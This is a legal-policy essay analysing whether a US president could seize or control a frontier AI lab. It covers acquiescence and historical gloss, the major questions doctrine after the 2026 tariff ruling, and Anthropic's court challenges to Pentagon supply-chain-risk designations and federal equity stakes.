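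Kavanaugh's dissent read *Dames & Moore* much more broadly. He correctly pointed out that in 1981 the Court upheld the suspension of claims based on the "general tenor" of Congress's laws and its acquiescence, without requiring clear authorization. The tariff case concerned the meaning of a statute, so it did not overrule *Dames & Moore* or reject historical gloss. But a government lawyer who relied on *Dames & Moore* to defend a seizure would now have to explain why six justices were wrong to call it so narrow, or why a company takeover is closer to a claims settlement than a tariff is.

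### When silence counts as consent

*Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (Bradley and Morrison 2012) identifies two ideas behind acquiescence, a term judges often treat as if its meaning were obvious. The first is agreement, in which both branches have concluded that a practice is lawful and a court gives weight to their shared view. The second is waiver, in which Congress has given up something it could have defended, perhaps as part of a larger political bargain that a court could not untangle. A court applying the agreement theory would want evidence that members of Congress had considered whether a seizure was legal, while under the waiver theory it might be enough that they had not objected.

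Both ideas depend on Congress defending its own powers, as James Madison expected it to. Bradley and Morrison drew on political science to argue that it often does not. Passing a bill is difficult, a president can veto it, and an individual member gains little from protecting Congress's powers. Many members also identify more with their party than with Congress, a problem Jackson had raised in 1952. Congress may therefore be silent only because opponents of a seizure lack the votes.

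The two scholars thought courts should still consider past practice, but with more caution about treating inaction as consent, and they wanted judges to look for objections outside formal legislation. They thought a practice deserved more weight when it was old and both parties had followed it, since party loyalty is then a less likely explanation for the silence. This seems a sensible test, but it doesn't specify how many years or incidents are enough, and neither do the cases. In *Midwest Oil*, 252 land withdrawals were enough, while three plant seizures were not enough in the steel case.

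Roisman, whose article criticizes the acquiescence approach and then tries to rescue it, also found that lawyers had long used it without working out how it should operate. *Doing Gloss*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, connects the method to the reasons a court might have for crediting past practice. One common reason is that a practice that has lasted for generations probably contains some accumulated wisdom. That reason has little force for frontier AI, because no government has run a frontier lab long enough to learn whether doing so works.

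Powers can nevertheless shift over time without any formal change to the Constitution. In *History and the Separation of Powers*, Chachko (2025) describes case studies in a later book by Bradley showing that sustained practice by Congress and presidents had redefined the powers of each. Much of this happens outside court. In 2011 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Obama could use military force in Libya without Congress, relying heavily on earlier operations that it said Congress had acquiesced to. A president who wanted to seize a lab would probably ask the same office for an opinion, and it could cite past seizures in the same way. Officials might act on that opinion and copy the model weights before any judge had read it.

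### Could the interventions of 2025 and 2026 start a practice?

The government has never seized an AI company, so it would have to describe the practice more broadly, perhaps as presidential control of industries that matter to national security. Its lawyers would then have to say that taking over an AI lab is much like taking over an aircraft plant in 1941. That would conflict with their argument that AI is too new for the old seizure statutes to cover, because a court that accepted the comparison would have good reason to apply those statutes too.

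The government could add more recent examples, such as its stakes in 40 companies, its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, its temporary restriction on Fable 5 and its unpublished framework for licensing models. If Congress does not respond to these actions, a future president might cite them as evidence that Congress acquiesced.

The record is weak so far. The government began taking the stakes only in 2025, and one administration has taken all of them, so the practice has no bipartisan history. Anthropic challenged its designation in court, so it is hard to call that measure unquestioned. Congress also cannot knowingly accept the terms of a framework that the administration has not published.

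The larger problem is that these measures are not seizures. After *Medellin*, the government would need a record of doing what it claims the power to do, which is to put officials in charge of a business against its owners' wishes. Buying shares with a company's agreement does not create that record. The government might argue that some companies agreed only because they feared something worse. That would make the purchases look more like takings, but it would be an awkward argument for the government to make in court.

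A relevant practice could still develop in stages. Suppose presidents of both parties keep acquiring stakes over the next 20 years and begin to choose directors. After an accident, one of them puts officials in charge of a lab for a few days, and nobody sues because the lab gets its property back quickly. A later president does the same for a month. Each episode would appear in the next legal opinion. Frankfurter, who gave practice more weight than Black did, warned that the accumulation of dangerous power "does not come in a day."

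Congress could interrupt such a record without passing a law. A resolution by one house, a critical committee report or a hostile hearing is not binding, but it would show that someone had questioned the practice, and Bradley and Morrison argue that courts should take such objections into account. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 could do this in their first week. If they did nothing, a court would have more reason than before to treat congressional silence as consent, because party loyalty to a Republican president would not explain the silence.

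Congress might strengthen the president's claim more by legislating than by staying silent. Suppose it passed a law on how the Treasury should manage its shares in AI companies and spend the dividends. Under the reasoning of *Dames & Moore*, government lawyers could argue that the law approved the way presidents had acquired the shares, much as the 1949 law approved the settlements whose proceeds it distributed. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that it implies no such approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 similarly bars anyone from inferring authority to send troops into hostilities from a law that does not specifically grant it.

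## Does the major questions doctrine limit the president as well as agencies?

Past practice and congressional silence give a president weak support for seizing a company, so he would probably look for a statute and might have to stretch the meaning of an old one. When an official claims that a statute grants a power of vast economic and political significance, the major questions doctrine requires him to show that Congress clearly authorized it.

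The doctrine would not affect Order A, because the president cites no statute for a court to interpret. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the doctrine's strongest advocate on the Supreme Court, accepts that it does not apply when a president uses only his own constitutional powers. The doctrine matters for Order B, where the president needs statutory language from 1948, such as "articles or materials," to cover an AI company seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

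### What counts as clear authorization

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its statutory power to base pollution limits on the "best system of emission reduction" let it push the electricity industry away from coal nationwide. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, six to three. The majority accepted that the word "system" could be read that broadly, but held that a power of that size required more than a plausible reading. The secretary of education lost for the same reason in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), where he had relied on an emergency power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as authority to cancel $430 billion of debt.

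In most of these cases, the executive branch claimed a very large power under an old statute that nobody had previously read as granting it. The Court has never set a dollar threshold. It has applied the doctrine to an eviction ban with an effect of nearly $50 billion and to a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers.

Clear authorization is harder to define. Kavanaugh's dissent in the 2026 tariff case lists four considerations, which Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett had also drawn from the precedents:

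- whether people would have expected the power from the statute when Congress passed it;
- how the executive branch has interpreted the statute since;
- whether the action fits the official's usual responsibilities;
- whether the official relies on an obscure or minor provision.

Congress does not have to name the exact power. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court let the health department require vaccination for millions of health care workers, although the statute mentioned only safety conditions in general. Judges can also apply the four considerations very differently. Kavanaugh thought all four supported Trump's tariffs, while Gorsuch thought three of them counted against them.

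### The split over federal contractors

The early cases involved agencies, and some judges thought the doctrine should not apply to a president. The appeals courts divided over this after September 2021, when Biden ordered federal contractors, which employ about a fifth of American workers, to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. He relied on a 1949 procurement law that lets a president set policies he considers necessary for economical and efficient government purchasing.

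In December 2022 the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against the order, two to one. The majority saw no reason to treat the president differently from an agency, since the doctrine protects Congress's power to make laws and either could take that power. In April 2023 the appeals court that covers California sided with Biden. Its judges reasoned that the doctrine applies to agencies, whose officials do not answer directly to voters as a president does. They added that the government was acting as a buyer setting terms for its suppliers. Biden withdrew the requirement that May, and the court later vacated its decision because the dispute had ended. The decision therefore does not bind judges in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

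Courts also disagreed about Biden's order setting a $15 minimum wage for work on federal contracts. The appeals court in Denver upheld it in April 2024, in a case brought by river-rafting companies that operate on federal land, and found that the order wasn't extraordinary enough to trigger the doctrine. The appeals court in San Francisco ruled against the order that November. Trump revoked the order in March 2025.

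The argument about voters seems weak. Agency heads answer to the president, so the difference in accountability is small. Gorsuch has pointed out that Congress has particular trouble taking a power back from a president, who can veto the attempt. The distinction between the president and agencies would also be hard to apply to a seizure, because a cabinet secretary would carry out the order and be the defendant, as Sawyer was in 1952.

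The argument about the government as a buyer would not help with Order B either. A company can turn down an ordinary federal contract, but if it refuses a section 18 order, the president may take its plant.

### The tariff decision

In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Small businesses and a dozen states sued. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but let them continue during the appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) reports that the government had collected more than $200 billion by the time the case ended. If courts similarly let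 a seizure continue during an appeal, officials would control the lab for months.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government relied on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation." Roberts wrote for the majority that many statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which the power to regulate included a power to tax. None of the eight other verbs in the same list involves raising revenue. Lim (2026) observed in *What Makes a Question “Major”?* that the Court's main analysis rested on IEEPA's text and structure.

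Roberts applied the major questions doctrine to the president's own action and did not suggest that presidents deserve easier treatment than agencies. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, yet no president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the law's almost 50 years. The laws Congress wrote for tariffs also set limits, and one of them caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days. Roberts thought Congress would not have given up so much power in vague words.

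Roberts also rejected two exceptions to the doctrine, one for emergency statutes and one for foreign affairs. The government argued that courts should read emergency statutes broadly because nobody can foresee every emergency, but the Court had already rejected that argument in the student loan case. Roberts accepted that presidents have some foreign affairs powers of their own and that Congress often means to give them flexibility. He saw no reason to extend that reasoning to tariffs, since the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs.

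Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without the doctrine, which she has opposed since 2022. She noted that IEEPA's nine verbs and the eleven kinds of transaction they govern combine into 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue. Jackson added that committee reports from 1941 and 1977 described a power to freeze and control foreign property.

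Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch considers it a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power by requiring clear words, even where broad words would normally be enough. Some of his historical examples involve taking property. In 1786, an English court ruled against a cutlers' company that had seized supposedly shoddy forks, because Parliament had not expressly given it a power of forfeiture.

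Barrett objected that judges should not reject a statute's most natural meaning to discipline Congress. She treats the doctrine as part of reading words in context. In the student loan case, she had imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. An overnight trip to an amusement park would be fun, but most parents would not think they had authorized it.

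In a dissent joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, Kavanaugh supported the doctrine but thought Trump had satisfied it. The government had defended President Richard Nixon's 10 percent tariff of 1971 under the same words in an earlier statute, and an appeals court had agreed. Alternatively, Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

Thomas also wrote separately to argue that Congress may not delegate the power to make rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property, no matter how clearly it words the statute. In his view, Congress may delegate power over imports because importing is a privilege.

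### Which justices accept what

| Justices | The doctrine in general | The doctrine in foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Requires clear authorization | Applies to tariffs; other powers left open |
| Gorsuch | Requires clear authorization | Applies, perhaps with less force where the president has a related power of his own |
| Barrett | Helps find the most natural reading | Joined Roberts on tariffs |
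| Kagan, Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson | Reject it as a special rule | Reject it |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Require clear authorization | Would not apply it |

Six justices therefore accept the doctrine in some form, and none of them argued that a president is exempt merely because he is not an agency. Even Kavanaugh tested Trump's tariffs against the same four considerations he would use for an agency's rule. A president who claimed that exemption today would have little support on the Court, although no majority has rejected it.

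The Congressional Research Service explains that lower courts must follow only the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined. Those parts interpret IEEPA. His use of the doctrine and his rejection of the two exceptions are not binding. When a majority agrees on a result but not on the reasons, lower courts may follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result. Kavanaugh doubted that this would make Roberts's analysis binding, since three of the six justices in the majority reject the doctrine. By his count, six justices would not apply it in foreign affairs, and he considered the question at least open. Majorities joined the reasoning in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, so those decisions are still binding.

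Lawyers disagree about how much the decision weakened the doctrine. The Regulatory Review found the doctrine more tenuous afterward. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* counts a different interpretation in each of the seven opinions and expects lower courts to deal with the consequences. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) says the ruling might change how courts treat delegated power well outside trade. *Major Questions, Major Drama* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, still advises companies to consider raising the doctrine against government actions with a large impact, because a majority of the justices remain willing to use it. This advice seems right for an AI lab, whose lawyers lose little by raising the doctrine but would take a risk by depending on it.

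### Is section 18 clear enough for Order B?

The government would first answer that section 18 expressly grants the power to seize. The section lets the president "take immediate possession" of a facility, so the government would not have to infer the power from a vague verb, as it did when it claimed tariff power under IEEPA, which does not mention tariffs.

The government could also use one of Roberts's arguments. He objected that Trump's reading of IEEPA would let presidents ignore the limits in the tariff laws. In Order B, the president would obey the limits Congress set by following section 18's notice and waiting rules. He would lose this advantage if he split the order into small pieces to avoid the wait.

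The lab would reply that an express power to seize something does not settle what the president may seize. The secretary of education had an express power to waive and modify loan rules, and he lost because he used it too broadly. *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* is a closer comparison. The Food and Drug Administration could regulate "drugs," which Congress had defined to include articles intended to affect the functions of the body. Nicotine fits that definition, but the Court held that the agency could not regulate tobacco products. Similarly, a drive holding model weights might be an article in the ordinary sense, but that might not allow the president to seize the company that made it. The comparison is imperfect because Congress has not passed laws about AI labs comparable to its tobacco laws.

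The four considerations point in different directions for Order B:

- A Congress thinking about factories in 1948 would not have expected section 18 to cover an AI company. It would have expected the law to cover new kinds of military equipment, though, since weapons were changing quickly.
- No president has used section 18 against an AI lab, and Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a different statute. That is weak evidence about what section 18 means. Kavanaugh argued that emergency powers do not disappear through lack of use, and the same seems true of a law that applies only when a supplier fails to deliver.
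- Equipping the armed forces is normal work for a president and a defense secretary, but running a consumer chatbot business is not.
- The possession clause is neither obscure nor minor.

A court would also have to decide how major the question is, and the more the president took, the greater an obstacle the doctrine would be. The order itself is for $200 million, tiny compared with $430 billion of student debt. A judge might not consider the case major at all if officials occupied one building to produce copies of a finished model. But if they claimed the lab's weights, code, contracts and revenue, the lab could point to its whole value and to every business that depends on its models.

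The largest claim probably fails even without the doctrine, because section 18 covers only facilities. The doctrine would matter most for claims where section 18's wording is ambiguous, such as an order for continuing access to a model, an order for a model that does not exist yet, or an argument that possession of an office includes control of everything its employees can reach from their computers. If a judge found the government's and the lab's readings about equally good, the doctrine would be a reason to choose the lab's.

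The doctrine would do more damage to the broadest readings of other statutes. The Defense Production Act gives the president power to "allocate" facilities but does not mention putting an official in charge of a company, and the Communications Act gives the president power over wire facilities but does not mention data centers. A president who read either power into these statutes would be doing what the agencies did in the earlier cases. IEEPA would be hard to use for the same reason, and six justices have now described its verbs as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce.

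### Would national security be an exception?

The government would also argue that the doctrine should not apply to military supply. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025, and repeated in the tariff case, that the doctrine does not reflect what Congress ordinarily intends on national security. One of his examples was *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The Court's principal opinion read those words to let the military detain an American citizen inside the United States, although Congress had not mentioned detention. The government would argue that if general words allow the military to hold a citizen, general words should also allow it to take a company's drives.

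The lab could answer that the citizen in *Hamdi* had taken up arms with the Taliban, and that armies have always detained the enemies they capture. Taking over a domestic company is not a traditional part of fighting a war in the same way.

The footnote in Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel case that Kavanaugh relied on could also help the lab, because it accepts broader delegation only in foreign affairs and a seizure in San Francisco looks domestic. Kavanaugh stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America, and the leading American labs build their models there.

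Gorsuch would allow a narrower exception. He suggested that the doctrine may have less force where the president and Congress share authority, as with the army, which Congress raises and the president commands. Government lawyers would say that section 18 belongs in that shared area. But the Constitution makes Congress responsible for military supply, as Robert Jackson emphasized in 1952, so Gorsuch would probably apply the doctrine to Order B with nearly its usual force. He might relax it for Order C if the president used the wartime supply statute and needed a model to repel an attack that day.

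Thomas's vote is harder to predict. He joined Kavanaugh's dissent in full, including the exception, and he lists supporting armies among the powers Congress may delegate. But he also considers property a core private right, and a company's offices and servers are clearly property. He might vote to invalidate a statute that let the president take any company he thought important, no matter how clearly Congress had written it. Section 18 is safer on this point because Congress itself chose the condition for a seizure.

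Kristen Eichensehr of Harvard Law School finds it unsettled whether and how the Court will apply the doctrine in foreign affairs cases, according to the abstract of her essay reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026). In *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, Farber (2026) agrees with Gorsuch that broad emergency and national security laws invite abuse, but rejects Gorsuch's solution. The risk of abuse is a good reason to keep any exception to the doctrine narrow, since a president can describe almost any dispute with a frontier lab as a matter of national security.

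Of the nine justices who decided the tariff case, a lab could expect at most three to use the doctrine if the others saw Order B as a national security case, so it would need two more votes. It might persuade two of the dissenters that taking over an American company is a domestic matter, to which even Kavanaugh would apply the doctrine. Otherwise it would have to persuade at least two of Kagan's group that section 18, read in the ordinary way, does not cover what the president took. It could not count on those votes, because Kagan has read broad grants of power to agencies generously in the past. But a textual argument could also win over Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, as it did in the tariff case, so the lab's lawyers would probably begin with the words of section 18 and raise the doctrine second.

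## Can contracts, blacklisting and equity stakes give the president control without seizure?

A president does not need section 18 or any other seizure law if a lab agrees to what he wants. He can buy its models on his own terms, stop buying from it, or make the government a shareholder. These methods give him influence and occasionally a veto, but the lab's executives still answer to its board. Any legal dispute is then usually about whether he had authority to make the deal and whether the company really agreed to it.

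### Why the steel case matters less here

Truman seized the steel mills over their owners' objections and without a statute. When the government buys from a company or invests in it, the company usually agrees by contract, and the president can generally claim to be in Jackson's first category because Congress has passed many laws on how agencies choose suppliers. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private business, free to decide whom it deals with and on what terms.

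The president's freedom to choose contractors has limits. In 1995 President Bill Clinton barred companies from large federal contracts if they permanently replaced striking workers. A federal appeals court struck down the order the next year because labor law allowed employers to hire permanent replacements. The court thought Clinton was using the government's purchases to regulate the labor market, which Congress had already regulated differently.

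Anthropic cited the steel case when it challenged Trump's order of 27 February 2026, which told every federal agency to stop using its products. It argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in August. She found that Anthropic had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he has over agencies' purchases. This was the only claim on which she ruled entirely for the government. Anthropic won on free speech, due process and the wording of a statute. Another lab facing pressure short of seizure would probably do best with those same arguments.

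### From the ban to two designations

Trump's order gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

Hegseth's boycott threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its Pentagon contract. The contract was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, or 0.2 percent of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, because so many large companies sell to the military.

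The paperwork came afterward. On 2 March, the next business day, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memo on the danger Anthropic posed. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a new contract.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
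| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information-technology product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Which court reviews it | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress had assigned the two statutes to different courts. It filed its California complaint on 9 March, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, and the government appealed a week later.

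The D.C. Circuit in Washington was less receptive. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

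### The California ruling: punishment for speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Lin found that Anthropic had proved all of this. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Anthropic's restrictions had been in its terms for two years. In that time, the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern until the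 dispute became public.

The government replied that it would have designated Anthropic for refusing the contract term even if Amodei had said nothing in public. Lin thought the government's own filings undercut this claim. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract, so accepting the term would not have removed the supposed danger. It had also abandoned its original claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

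Courts give the government more latitude in managing its contractors, much as they do with its employees. Lin decided that this latitude did not apply, because ordering private companies not to deal with each other is an exercise of sovereign power. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first, that the company was not an adversary within the meaning of the law, and that nothing in section 3252 let Hegseth order a boycott. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

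Lin's ruling left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The Washington ruling: what the company does, not why

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The 2018 law behind section 4713 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function. Anthropic argued that these words describe spies and saboteurs. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group critical of the ruling, the majority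 read "manipulate" neutrally, as skillfully controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product to deny a function, even if its reasons are good.

The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. But the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the parties had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that press reports in the court record linked the disagreement to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Lin had treated both the refusals and the disagreement as minor. She noted that the refusals happened when a health agency used the commercial version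 of Claude, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

Anthropic's best factual point was that it cannot access or alter a model after deployment. The majority answered that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The military will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. This description of the technology seems right, and it would apply to any frontier lab.

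On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. On due process, it held that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic afterward, and that any error in notice was harmless because the company later made its case and lost.

Henderson used the same methods of interpretation but reached the opposite result. She thought "manipulate" should be read in light of the verbs around it in the statute, which involve malice or stealth. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means," while Anthropic had openly enforced a term in its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

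Henderson's reading seems better. A supplier's refusal to license a particular use is ordinary in commerce, and the statute's wording would be an odd way for Congress to describe it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority does have one good textual argument, which is that section 3252, the older law, refers to "an adversary," while Congress wrote "any person" in 2018.

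The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. They do conflict on free speech, but they were reviewing different measures. Before Amodei's public statement of 26 February, Hegseth had already threatened to exclude Anthropic if it refused his term. The timing supports the majority's view of why the Pentagon stopped buying, but it does not explain why a bank that also sells services to the navy should have had to give up Claude.

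On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

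### How much control a blacklist gives

A designation deprives the military of a product that Hegseth himself had praised for its "exquisite capabilities," and it does not give the president the use of anything. It gives him control over Anthropic only if the company changes its terms to have the designation lifted.

Blacklisting may work better on other companies. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a lab that restricts how the military uses its products knows that the government can exclude it because of those restrictions. Its safest course is to accept "all lawful uses" or stay out of defense work.

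The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Section 4713 covers the agency's own contracts and the subcontracts under them. Even under section 3252, the Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Hegseth never withdrew the announcement, and a cautious company might have dropped Claude rather than rely on a government lawyer's statement in court.

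### The Intel stake

The government gained more formal rights over Intel, but still not control. On 22 August 2025 the chipmaker agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9 percent stake, to the Commerce Department for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the government paid about 17 percent less than the market price.

About $5.7 billion of the price came from grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act, the chip-subsidy law of 2022, but had not yet received. The other $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its contract-manufacturing business fell below 51 percent. That right discourages Intel from selling the factories, so it constrains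 management without an order from any official.

The administration relied on the CHIPS Act for authority. The law lets the commerce secretary award financial assistance and enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms he considers appropriate. Defenders of the deal can point out that the Biden administration had already used this flexibility to require companies that received large grants to share unexpected profits, and that taking stock is another way for taxpayers to share in the gains.

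Critics reply that the CHIPS Act does not mention buying shares. Congress provided the money to get chip factories built, and federal law limits agencies to spending funds on the purposes for which Congress appropriated them. The deal arguably gave Intel less reason to build, because it freed the company from some conditions of the original grants. Senator Bernie Sanders, who welcomed the Intel deal in 2025, had proposed in 2022 that companies receiving CHIPS money be required to give the government warrants or stock, but Congress did not adopt the idea. By contrast, when Congress wanted the Treasury to share in the gains from the 2008 bank rescue, it required warrants in the law itself.

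The government has a respectable case because the words "other transactions" are broad, but the critics better explain what Congress thought it was authorizing.

### Could the government take shares in an AI lab?

In 2026 the administration's interest in equity stakes spread to AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly proposed a 5 percent federal stake. The Intel deal is a poor model because frontier labs have no comparable unpaid federal grants to convert into shares.

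At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking in its stock offering, a 5 percent stake bought at full price would cost $70 billion, almost eight times what the government paid for its Intel shares. Congress would have to appropriate the money, and no general statute lets a president buy whatever shares he likes.

The Defense Production Act's Title III, on loans and purchases, is the most likely existing source of authority. It lets a president support the production of a critical technology when industry cannot supply what defense needs. But it refers to buying the technology, not the company. It also caps spending on any one shortfall at $50 million unless Congress allows more. A president can waive the cap in a declared emergency, but could still spend only what Congress had put in the Act's fund.

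A lab could give the shares to the government, though agencies generally need a statute to accept gifts. Under 31 U.S.C. 3113, the Treasury may accept stock as a gift to reduce the public debt, but only on the condition that it sells the stock. To keep the voting rights, the government would do better to use 15 U.S.C. 1522, which lets the commerce secretary accept and hold gifts of property that help the department's work. That work includes promoting American industry, so a donated stake might qualify. But Congress presumably had smaller gifts in mind than $70 billion of stock, and a challenger could argue under the major questions doctrine that the statute doesn't authorize one that large.

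The president is in a stronger position once the government lawfully owns shares, because managing public property is routine executive work. In *Midwest Oil*, the Supreme Court let President Taft protect federal land on his own authority, and voting federal shares seems closer to that than to seizing a steel mill. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for federal property, so Congress could require the shares to be sold or forbid officials to vote them. Dividends would ordinarily go to the Treasury, and the president could not spend them without another appropriation.

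A 5 percent voting stake would also give the government little control by itself. At Anthropic, the founders' special share and the trust that elects most directors would outvote it, and at OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. The government would get more control from a side agreement that required its consent to specified decisions, as its golden share in U.S. Steel does. It could not gradually increase its stake until the lab became a government agency, because 31 U.S.C. 9102 forbids an agency to acquire a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it.

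### The case for public terms

Defenders of these arrangements make the serious argument that elected officials, and the commanders who answer to them, are responsible for how the country fights. If a private supplier can decide which lawful missions its product will support, part of that responsibility passes to people nobody elected. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, where he is a senior fellow. He also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a vendor taking on mission-critical work while keeping control over lawful military uses.

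Taxpayers funded much of the early research behind AI and now pay for AI through defense contracts. Private investors who take large risks expect shares in return, and it is hard to see why taxpayers should accept less. This view has supporters in both parties, as Sanders's support for the Intel deal shows.

Both arguments justify letting the government set terms for what it buys or funds. When the Pentagon insists on "all lawful uses," it is acting like any demanding customer, and Anthropic never denied its right to choose another supplier. But neither argument justifies letting the government force a company's other customers to leave, or demand shares from a company that has not asked it for money.

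### When does pressure become compulsion?

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make someone give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it was free to deny. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and regularly criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that the county could drop him for ordinary business reasons but not in retaliation for his opinions, unless its interests as a contracting party outweighed his interest in free speech.

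The government may still decide what it is paying for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court distinguished conditions that define a federal program from conditions that control what a recipient does outside it. It struck down a rule that required groups to declare their opposition to prostitution if they received money to fight AIDS. By that standard, the Pentagon can insist on a version of Claude that will help plan a lawful strike. It cannot make Anthropic stop publishing essays about the dangers of AI, and it would have trouble justifying a demand that the company remove restrictions from the version it sells to everyone else.

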